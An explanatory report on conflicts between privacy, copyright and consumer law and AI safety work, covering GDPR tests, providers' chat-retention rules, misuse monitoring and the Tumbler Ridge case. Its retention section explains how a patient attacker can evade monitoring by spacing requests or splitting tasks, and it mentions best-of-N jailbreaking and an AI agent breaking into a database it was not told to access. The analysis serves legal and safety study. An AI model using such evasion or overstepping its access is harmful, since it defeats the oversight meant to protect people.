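# When privacy, copyright and consumer law conflict with AI safety practices

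## What the laws require and what safety work needs

Companies that build AI systems watch for dangerous use, keep records, test their models and report accidents. Lawmakers wrote most privacy, copyright and consumer law for other purposes, and some of it makes this work harder. For example, a chatbot company's software might flag a conversation in which a user asks repeatedly, in different words, how to grow a dangerous bacterium at home. The safety staff want to keep the chat because they may need to compare it with later ones from the same account or show a regulator what happened. The user then asks the company to delete it. European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, with exceptions. Rules that mostly predate chatbots determine whether the company may keep the chat, for how long and in what form.

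### Privacy law

The EU's main privacy law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), covers personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. This includes a chat log tied to an account. Three of the GDPR's principles matter most for safety work, and the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* illustrates each with an everyday example.

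Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. A bank may check its own client's data to see whether the client qualifies for a better loan, but it may not pass the data to insurers without the client's explicit consent. Data minimisation means that the company may use only the data its purpose needs. A car-sharing firm can ask for a name, an address and a card number, but not for racial origin. Storage limitation means that the company may keep data only for as long as its purpose requires. Ten years is too long for a recruitment office to keep CVs, since its clients want a job in the short or medium term. The GDPR sets no general time limit, so each company has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

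A company also needs a legal ground for using personal data at all. The GDPR lists six, and three come up in AI safety.

Consent is the most familiar legal basis and often the least useful. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe the law as sceptical of "take it or leave it" consent. People can also withdraw consent at any time, so a monitoring system that depends on it will catch few of its targets. Legal obligation applies only when EU or member-state law requires the company to use the data. A Californian statute does not qualify on its own, and neither does a company's voluntary safety policy.

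That leaves legitimate interest, which much misuse monitoring probably has to rely on. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains how this ground applies to AI models. The company has to pass a three-step test and should write down its reasoning before it starts.

1. **A legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. Safety work should usually manage this. The EDPB's examples of possible legitimate interests include detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection in an information system.
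2. **Necessity.** Using the data must serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way of serving it.
3. **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Sources disagree about how effective the less intrusive alternative in the second step has to be. The EDPB writes of alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". It also quotes Miguel Poiares Maduro, who advised the EU's top court in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign nationals and set a lower standard when he wrote that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". Suppose a filter that scans for key phrases catches 70% of dangerous requests, and software that analyses whole conversations catches 95%. Under Maduro's standard, the filter might be adequate, which would make the wider analysis unnecessary and therefore unlawful. Under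 the "just as effectively" standard, the company may proceed to step three.

Most companies in a digest of regulators' decisions failed at the balancing step, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Regulators look at how private the data is, how many people it concerns, whether children are among them, and whether people could reasonably expect the use. Misuse monitoring can count for or against a company. The EDPB warns that indiscriminate collection of training data may create a sense of surveillance and lead people to censor themselves. A user who knows that staff may read a chat has the same reason to hold back. According to the National Law Review, the board's draft guidelines also caution that some security measures involve extensive analysis of what people write to each other, which affects the balance. But the EDPB also lets regulators consider whether a company has controls against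 deepfakes, phishing and other misuse of its model.

Even if a company passes all three steps, a person can object to a use that rests on legitimate interest. The company must then stop unless it needs the data for legal claims or shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The user in the opening example could try objecting as well as asking for deletion.

Some of these rules may change. In October 2026, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR. They want to keep its definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymisation, and clarify the lawful ground for using personal data to train AI. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin. The existing text applies until the institutions agree.

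The United States has no comparable federal statute. It followed what Hoofnagle and colleagues call a sectoral model, with separate laws for fields such as credit reporting, and left many other uses of data to the general consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and by 2026 nearly half the states had one, according to *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026). All these laws apply to out-of-state companies that do business with residents or collect data about them, and all exempt data that certain federal laws already cover. Congress looks unlikely to replace the state laws soon because of midterm elections and other priorities, according to experts who spoke to Quinlan (2026) for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*.

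Under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for private businesses, a company needs a person's knowledge and consent to collect, use or disclose personal information, unless a listed exception applies, such as an emergency that threatens somebody's life. The statute has no general ground of legitimate interest, so a Canadian safety team can't rely on the three-step test that a European team would use.

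### Copyright and consumer law

Under copyright law, anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission or an exception, and training a model involves a great deal of copying. In the United States the main exception is fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. The test depends so heavily on the facts that a developer may not know whether its copying is lawful until it has been through a lawsuit. The EU instead has a specific exception, in a 2019 directive, for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. For scientific research, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works to which they have lawful access. Others may do so for any purpose unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online material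 requires a machine-readable notice. Copyright infringement can also matter under privacy law. The EDPB lists infringement of intellectual property among the things that can make an interest unlawful, so a company that copies illegally may fail the first step of the legitimate-interest test.

Consumer law covers what companies tell their customers and how they treat them. In the United States, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important enough to affect their choices, even if the company didn't mean to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC enforces these rules, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In the EU, mainly national consumer authorities enforce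 consumer law. Consumer law applies to a promise to delete chats after 30 days and to a claim that a model is safe for teenagers. If a safety team quietly keeps the chats for a year, the broken promise creates a consumer law problem even where privacy law would have allowed the longer period.

### What safety work needs

Six practices recur in the disputes between these laws and AI safety.

| Practice | What it involves | What it needs | Law most likely to bear on it |
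|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | Automated and human review of what users ask a model, to find dangerous or forbidden use | Access to conversations and time to compare them | Privacy, consumer |
| Audit trails | Records from which an outsider can later reconstruct what a system did and why | Detailed logs that last | Privacy |
| Bias testing | Comparing how a system treats different groups | Data on ethnicity, health, religion and the like | Privacy |
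| Training-data documentation | Recording, and sometimes publishing, what went into a model | Disclosure of sources | Copyright, privacy |
| Outside testing | Independent researchers probing a model for faults | Access, and often attempts to get round safeguards | Copyright |
| Incident reporting | Telling a regulator or the public what went wrong | Evidence and candour | Privacy, consumer |

Companies differ in what they disclose about the first of these. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines when US AI companies refer users to the authorities. It counts a company as giving notice of "detection and review" only if its documents describe a procedure, such as automated detection, human reviewers or the screening of inputs and outputs. A clause that only reserves the power to find a violation does not count. The distinction also matters in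 Europe, because users can hardly expect a practice that the company has never described.

Incident investigators need the most data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that organisations may have to monitor systems continuously and preserve the logs to capture the evidence investigators need. The paper acknowledges that logging user data raises privacy concerns. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, does not fully remove these concerns, because attackers have shown they can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised data.

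Privacy law can also support safety work. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, points out that Article 25 of the GDPR obliges companies to take measures against the risks that their use of data creates for people's rights, so a company that ignores safety may breach privacy law. Similarly, the EDPB believes that a developer that wants regulators to treat its model as anonymous should be able to show how it tested the model against attempts to extract personal data, who ran the tests and what the results were. Safety teams want testing and documentation anyway.

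### Three kinds of conflict

People use the word "conflict" for several different problems, which need different remedies.

A **direct conflict** exists when obeying one legal duty makes it impossible to meet another or to carry out the safety practice. For example, a court orders a provider to keep all its chats while another law requires it to delete some.

**Legal uncertainty** exists where a safety practice may well be lawful but nobody can be sure until a court or regulator decides. For example, a researcher who uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards may not know whether this breaks the US anti-circumvention rule, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

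A **deterrent effect** exists where the practice is lawful but creates records or admissions that others can use against whoever carries it out. For example, a company writes a frank report on an accident, and a customer's lawyer later uses it against the company in court.

Only a direct conflict leaves a careful company with no lawful way to do what it wants. Official guidance may be enough to clear up uncertainty. A safe harbour can make the law less of a deterrent by protecting people who follow stated conditions from punishment or lawsuits.

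To tell which kind a case belongs to, it helps to ask exactly what the law forbids, whether an exception applies, and whether a less intrusive practice would work. The GDPR forbids keeping the flagged chat in identifiable form for longer than the stated purpose requires, but it does not ban keeping the chat outright. Whether the company may keep it therefore depends largely on whether it told users about its monitoring and set a time limit. One of the exceptions to the right to erasure may also apply.

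The company could intrude less by deleting everything except the flagged chats, replacing the account name with a code, and letting only a few people see the result. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) goes further. It proposes detecting psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations by examining only the AI's responses. Developers can check the detector's accuracy on synthetic conversations and outside datasets, so staff need not routinely read live chats. They encrypt the results and keep them only as long as the monitoring requires. This approach suits harm that the chatbot itself does, but it would work less well for the user with the bacterium. If the model refuses every time, its responses may look harmless, and the detector would miss the clearest sign of danger, which is in the user's messages.

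### Checking a claimed conflict

Companies sometimes benefit from a conflict between privacy and oversight. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that AI companies use privacy and safety technology to escape regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks used software to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge look for two strategies. In "avoidance", a company arranges its technology so that an existing rule no longer applies. In "change", it uses technology to influence future rules.

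Their most telling example of avoidance is Google's response to a 2021 consultation on the EU's draft AI Act. Google wanted the EU to give privacy-enhancing technologies priority over the draft's requirements for datasets. One such technology, federated learning, trains a model on users' own devices and sends back only the resulting updates, so the company never handles the raw data. Google argued that without the raw data it could not show that its datasets complied, or give regulators direct access to them. Protecting users' privacy in this way would therefore also have shielded Google from inspection. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for these technologies.

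Yew and Judge illustrate the second strategy with the testing of AI models. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety commitments. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both called the science "nascent", and Anthropic gave this as a reason for California not to legislate too prescriptively.

This evidence concerns incentives and effects, and does not prove motive. A company can believe in federated learning and also benefit from the lighter regulation, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. But the evidence is a good reason to check what a company gains from the conflict it describes. A provider that blames privacy law for its missing logs also has no logs for a court to read. Chats kept in the name of safety may also have another use, such as training models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that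 all the developers it examined collected chat data for model training by default, and that some companies' privacy notices were so general that they could cover almost any use.

Some conflicts are in the text of the statute, so the suspicion can go too far. Article 9 of the EU regulation prohibits the use of special category data, which includes ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, and then lists ten exceptions. Neither a company's legitimate interest nor testing for discrimination is among them. A developer that wants to know whether its hiring software turns down more applicants from one ethnic group is therefore banned by default from using the data it needs to find out. EU lawmakers evidently thought the problem was real, since they later added a special rule for bias testing to the AI Act. Google could have changed the design that caused its obstacle, but the ban in Article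 9 applies to ethnicity data whatever system the developer builds. Unless the people concerned give explicit consent, the developer usually needs another law to lift the ban.

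## Keeping chat records to detect misuse

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for chat logs, so each company chooses its own. The large providers' periods range from zero to seven years.

### How long the providers keep chats

In 2026 the consumer services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked to these periods.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Chats the user deletes | Flagged or human-reviewed chats |
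|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Longer if security or legal obligations require it |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 |
| Gemini | Until the auto-delete date in the user's settings, or up to 72 hours with activity saving off | Gone, except chats that reviewers have read | Up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |

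OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* does not specify how many days chats can be kept under its security exception. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* is more exact. It treats the text of a flagged chat separately from its classifier score, which is a software rating of how likely the chat is to break the rules, and sets a seven-year period for the score. Much the same rule covers Anthropic's business products. An older policy, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, applied the seven years to scores from all its products, whereas the current one mentions only flagged chats.

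Google keeps reviewed Gemini chats for three years, but they can't help anyone recognise a repeat offender because they aren't linked to user accounts. In its March 2025 privacy notice, Google (2025) explained that it stores these chats separately, so they remain when the user deletes everything else. Terms.Law, a legal information site, reported the same rule in September 2026. Reviewers read the chats partly to improve Google's products. For organisations that use Gemini through Google Workspace, administrators can set chats to delete automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, with 18 as the default.

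Developers mostly use these models through an API, which lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps them longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

### From a flag to a ban

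Misuse monitoring usually goes through five steps, and only some of them need the words of the chat.

1. A classifier, which is a model trained to recognise forbidden requests, scores each prompt and answer. It has to read the text, but only for a moment.
2. The system raises a flag if one score is high enough, or if several scores from the same account add up. For this it needs the scores, their dates and an account code.
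3. A member of staff reads the flagged chat to decide whether the classifier was right. This needs the text.
4. The company acts. The options that de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, lists range from a warning to restricted access to a ban, and in grave cases a company may also tell the police. Closing an account takes no text, but hearing an appeal does.
5. The company keeps a record so that it can recognise the user later or defend its decision. A score and a date are enough to recognise someone, while defending a decision usually takes the chat itself.

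Companies can restrict the third step considerably. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises business customers of its most capable models that by default no employee can read a stored chat. If the automated system flags a chat, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. The company deletes stored chats after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them.

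The second step causes most of the argument over retention, because some misuse only shows up across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Counting scores would probably catch that, but it would work less well against an attacker who splits a job into parts that each look innocent, since every part gets a low score. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed out tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. To detect a plan like that, a monitoring system has to compare what the requests were about.

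### What a longer log catches

Suppose a user sends one suspicious request every 20 days, starting on day 0, and the provider starts a review once its log holds three from the same account. If the provider deletes records after 30 days, the first request is gone before the third arrives on day 40. The log never holds more than two, so the review never starts, however long the user continues. If the provider keeps records for 90 days, the review starts on day 40.

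If *k* requests are sent *d* days apart, they span (*k* − 1) × *d* days, and the log has to keep records for at least that long. Here that is 2 × 20 = 40 days. A user who knows the retention period can evade detection by spacing requests further apart. Just over 15 days between requests is enough to evade the 30-day log, and just over 45 days is enough to evade the 90-day log. The longer log therefore limits a patient attacker to about eight requests a year instead of about 24, which is useful but does not stop the attack.

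A longer log also catches more innocent people. For example, if the classifier wrongly flags one chat in 1,000 and the errors are independent, an innocent user who has ten chats a day has about a 0.4% chance of at least three false flags in a 30-day log. In a 90-day log, the chance is about 6%. The provider could raise its threshold to compensate, but it would then lose some of the benefit of the longer log.

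The provider could also catch the user in the example without keeping the text for 90 days. For each flagged request, it could record an account code, the date, the type of danger and the score, and still delete the text after 30 days. This tally reaches three on day 40, the same day as the 90-day log. The 30-day log still holds the requests from days 20 and 40 at that point, so a reviewer can read two of the three.

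The first request is gone, though, along with the context that might have shown that the user was a microbiology student or was writing a thriller. If the user appeals and says that the classifier misread the request, nobody can check, and the company can't run a better classifier on it. A court or regulator that asks for proof gets a list of dates and has to trust the company about what they mean.

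A tally is still personal data, because the account code links it to a person. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning, distinguishes removing whole records from removing information from each record. A provider that deletes all its unflagged chats exposes fewer people, but anyone who gets hold of the remaining chats can read them in full. A tally exposes more people but reveals less about each. However, an entry reading "biological weapons, three times" could do an innocent user more damage than the chats themselves, which might have shown that the user did nothing wrong.

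### Zero data retention and its limits

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI grants it only to API customers that pass an approval process, so ordinary ChatGPT users cannot get it. Even for approved customers, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot compare it with the customer's earlier requests.

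In June 2026, Anthropic decided that zero data retention was too risky for its strongest models. It began to store all prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention for older models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under this rule. The latest are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. The rule made no difference to consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

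Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models in response to the retention requirement, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The GDPR does not forbid a 30-day log as such, so Willing goes too far in writing that such storage violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR for banks, hospitals and law firms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific complaints. A company that lets another vendor hold its data has to notify its own customers and change contracts, and many firms work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. These firms were mostly concerned about confidentiality, which a short retention period does little to protect if someone at Anthropic might read the file.

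Both companies responded with systems that let a customer keep the chats in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. The provider's software analyses the chats without letting the provider's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, in August, and Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September.

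The consultancy Convective describes OpenAI's version in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. When a classifier flags an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts it and saves it in the customer's storage, where the customer must leave it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index, and if the software finds a problem, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of the alert. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends the customer's security team a report that, according to Pogorelec, contains no prompts or responses.

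Anthropic's system reached public beta in November 2026. As a stopgap, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The offer names only the Fable models, although Willing's headline suggests that Anthropic has dropped the retention requirement for Mythos too. The default retention period is still 30 days for every model on the list.

So some of the text is still stored for 30 days, but in a different location. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, and that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

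How well this works depends on who the wrongdoer is. A customer such as a bank wants to catch a thief with a stolen password, a rogue employee, or an AI agent that breaks into a database it wasn't told to access. But if the customer itself is planning the attack, the detailed alerts go to the attacker. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity, but it cannot read the chats to check, and the customer decides whether to share anything. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models from a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then store and read what its classifiers flag. It has to tell the customer in writing first, which also warns a customer who is planning an attack.

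The design is also meant for customers with cloud storage and a security team. People who use Claude or ChatGPT at home have neither, so there is a stronger case for keeping their logs on the provider's servers.

### Studying all users at once

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) lets the company learn about misuse without following individual accounts. A language model reads each chat and writes a short summary that leaves out names and other private details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and uses these to group similar summaries. A model then gives each group a title and a description, and sorts the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups that are too small, because a description of three people's chats might identify those people, and then checks for any private details that remain. Analysts get a map of the topics and their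 sizes.

To test Clio, the team ran it on 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. It recovered the right topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can tell how much of the traffic is about common topics such as cooking or tax, but weaker evidence that it can detect rare misuse, especially when users disguise what they want. Clio has still found some misuse, such as a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single chat looked like a violation.

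Clio would not show the user who asks about bacteria every 20 days, because its minimum group size removes a handful of chats from one person. The company also can't use a group description to justify a ban or settle an appeal. Clio has to read the chats before it can summarise them, so somebody must store them at least briefly. Clio is a better substitute for long retention when the company wants to study trends, because the company can run it within the 30 days, keep the map and delete the chats.

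### Two logs under the legitimate-interest test

The GDPR's three-step test gives different results for keeping all chats for 30 days and keeping flagged chats for two years, as Anthropic does.

Two recitals help with the first part of the test, the company's interest. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide courts but are not binding like its articles. Under recital 47 of the GDPR, preventing fraud is a legitimate interest, and under recital 49 so is network and information security, such as stopping unauthorised access and malicious code. Monitoring for scams and stolen passwords fits these well. A user who asks how to grow a pathogen is committing neither fraud nor an attack on a network, so the company has to argue its interest without support from either recital, which should not be hard. But both recitals cover only what is "strictly necessary",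 which makes the second part of the test the difficult one.

Screening each request and storing nothing would be less intrusive than keeping a 30-day log, but also less effective, because it misses attacks spread over several requests. A log held by the customer is a stronger alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer one to businesses, so neither can easily claim that it needs its own readable copy of a bank's chats. That claim still holds for consumers' chats. Thirty days also seems long enough for most purposes. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in The Stack, defends monitoring across requests by saying that unusual activity is easier to detect "over hours or days".

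Detecting misuse is a poor reason to keep chat text for two years, because a company could recognise a returning user almost as well from a tally of past flags. A better reason is that a company that closes an account may have to answer an appeal or prove the misuse months later, and it needs the chat to do so. This supports keeping chats that led to a ban or are part of a live dispute, but gives much less support for keeping a chat that a classifier flagged and a reviewer then cleared.

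In the third part, the balancing, one danger to users is theft, since an intruder could take everything in the log that day. If chats arrive at a steady rate, a two-year log of all chats holds about 24 times as much as a 30-day log. A two-year log of only flagged chats may be much smaller than either. If the classifier flags one chat in 100, it holds about a week's worth of traffic, or a quarter of what is in the 30-day log. But flagged chats are the ones people would least like to see published.

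Another danger is that the company finds new uses for the data. An archived Anthropic policy lets the company use flagged chats to improve its detection of violations, including by training models, which is close to the original purpose. Product development would be harder to defend on that ground. Anthropic asks for separate permission for it, and may then keep chats for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies the user. A court can also order a company to keep chats it had promised to delete.

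Keeping chat records can also deter people from discussing sensitive subjects. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that people's exchanges with AI may be among the most sensitive records they will ever have. Someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts, or who wants to know whether a friend has taken a dangerous dose, has to use words that a classifier may flag. If they hold back, safety suffers as well as privacy.

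On balance, the 30-day log should pass for consumer services if the company tells users about it and lets few people read it. A two-year log of every chat would very likely fail. The two-year log of flagged chats is legally uncertain. It would be easier to defend if the company deleted false alarms promptly and kept only a count of the others once the time for appeals had passed. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models does not settle the matter because it gives no retention period for misuse logs.

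### Monitoring under American law

US law gives companies more room than European law to monitor chats for misuse. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts a company's access to its users' communications, but de Mello Barreto lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, and protecting the provider's rights and property. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, although critics often question whether that is enough. California's rule is closer to the European one. Staab and colleagues quote a provision that lets a business retain personal information only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose it was collected for, or to a compatible one.

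None of this requires a company to keep logs. De Mello Barreto considers whether Congress could impose such a duty and compares it with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Chats reveal much more than bank transfers, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the court gave constitutional protection to phone location records even though a phone company held them. De Mello Barreto therefore thinks requiring blanket logging might be unconstitutional. A safer law would set deletion dates, allow software to look only for specified catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons, and ban the police from using the data for anything else.

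Congress could instead require companies to report misuse they find without requiring them to look for it. The federal statute on child abuse images works this way, and it has survived constitutional challenges for that reason. But as de Mello Barreto notes, a company can avoid the duty by not monitoring, or by moving to encrypted systems that it cannot monitor.

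## Telling the police about a dangerous user: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A company that finds a dangerous user also has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided not to in June 2025, after its monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company closed her account instead, and eight months later she killed eight people.

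### From a closed account to a lawsuit

OpenAI concluded in 2025 that the account did not show an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its standard for going to the police (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*).

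When the press reported on the closed account later that month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Premier David Eby said in a statement from the B.C. government (2026) that the police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence that AI and social media companies held.

OpenAI answered with a letter to federal ministers. It wrote that it had made its reporting criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. It said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that under the new criteria it would report the account it had closed in June 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI also set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Global News asked when the new criteria had taken effect and got no answer. The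 date matters because if OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had already closed.

In April Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The lawsuits had already begun in March, when the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old girl, sued. Thirty witnesses to the shooting sued around the start of September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for walking out of mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September British Columbia announced its own negligence suit in a federal court in San Francisco.

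The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended referring the account to the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused. Its lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these allegations. The claim about the telephone call may be the hardest to prove, because it depends on what the police would have found and done eight months before the attack. OpenAI said it remained committed to working with governments and the police. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the related claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, firearms rules and mental health treatment.

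The province's privacy commissioner also asked OpenAI for information about its policies and about Van Rootselaar's interactions with its products. According to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June because, it said, OpenAI had not complied, and in September it ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order, and the office announced the challenge on 27 October, according to OIPC's *Newsroom*.

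The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, not the lack of a report to the police as such. The office also wants to know whether that use is appropriate, given that the answers may influence what people do. A privacy regulator is therefore demanding more disclosure about a user, and the company is resisting.

### What privacy law allowed

OpenAI cited its own standard of risk, not a legal barrier, as its reason for not alerting the police. Canadian and American law both allow some reports, though more narrowly than the lawsuits might suggest.

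PIPEDA, the Canadian privacy statute, normally requires a company to have consent before it discloses personal information. The company can disclose without consent if the police bring a warrant, or if they ask for the information, identify their legal authority and explain that they need it for an investigation. These exceptions help only when the police already know whom to ask about. A company that goes to the police unasked has to rely on a different exception.

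| Exception | When the company may report | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, crime | It has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit | The report goes to a government institution |
| PIPEDA, emergency | An emergency threatens somebody's life, health or security, and the recipient needs the information | The company tells the user in writing without delay |
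| US Stored Communications Act, emergency | It believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | The report goes to a "governmental entity" |

All three permit a report and none requires one.

PIPEDA's emergency exception requires the company to notify the user it has reported, and a user who learns of the report might hide a weapon or attack sooner. The crime exception does not require notice, but it applies only if the company has reasonable grounds to think that someone has broken the law or is about to, and a violent fantasy is not a crime.

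The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that British Columbia also has its own privacy statute, which applies to activity within the province in place of PIPEDA's main rules. It too has an exception for compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety, again with notice to the person concerned. A report from San Francisco to the police in Tumbler Ridge crosses the border, so it isn't obvious which statute would govern it, though this would make little difference in a real emergency.

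American law is less certain, because courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with services such as email in mind. It bars certain providers from disclosing the contents of users' communications unless an exception applies.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act covers chatbots. She points out that for more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search terms as the contents of a communication, and a prompt looks much like a search term. The US government seems to agree, since an agent who sought a warrant for ChatGPT records cited the Act in the application. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have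 just copied a template meant for email.

OpenAI relied partly on the Act when it asked a federal judge in California to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed in the lawsuits. Judge Corley refused on 3 December 2026. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also rejected what she called a "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, noting that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest and that its government opposed the sealing. Corley ordered the release of the records on 8 December, apart from chats about weapons and explosives.

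Her decision leaves open whether the Act applies. She was deciding whether the public may read court documents, and she found only that OpenAI had not proved that the Act applies. Another judge who hears a fuller argument could still agree with Pfefferkorn.

If the Act does not cover chatbots, it would not have stopped OpenAI from giving the chats to the police in 2025. If it does, the company would have needed an exception. The emergency exception only allows disclosure to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so it leaves out the RCMP. OpenAI could have gone to the FBI, because the exception covers danger to "any person", including someone abroad. It could also have given the RCMP the account holder's name, since the Act puts far fewer limits on sharing records that don't reveal what a user wrote. But explaining why the name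 mattered would probably have counted as disclosing the contents of the chats.

Consent might offer a way around the gap, because the Act allows disclosure if either the sender or the intended recipient of a message agrees. If OpenAI is the intended recipient of a prompt, it could consent to its own disclosure, and the Act would then protect users very little. Terms of service that tell users about police referrals might also count as consent from the sender.

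Privacy law therefore did not forbid a report by a company that had good grounds to expect an attack, and it left the decision to OpenAI. But OpenAI's judgement also affects what is lawful, because a company can use an emergency exception only if it believes there is an emergency. Sending the chats to the police might have been unlawful under the American Act if OpenAI's leaders honestly saw no imminent danger, but they could probably have used the exception if they accepted a reviewer's view that an attack was likely. OpenAI's newer criteria are closer to the legal limit, since they cover a "potential risk of imminent violence", which may fall short of an emergency that requires disclosure without delay. This is legal uncertainty rather than a direct conflict, and a statute or official guidance could remove most of it.

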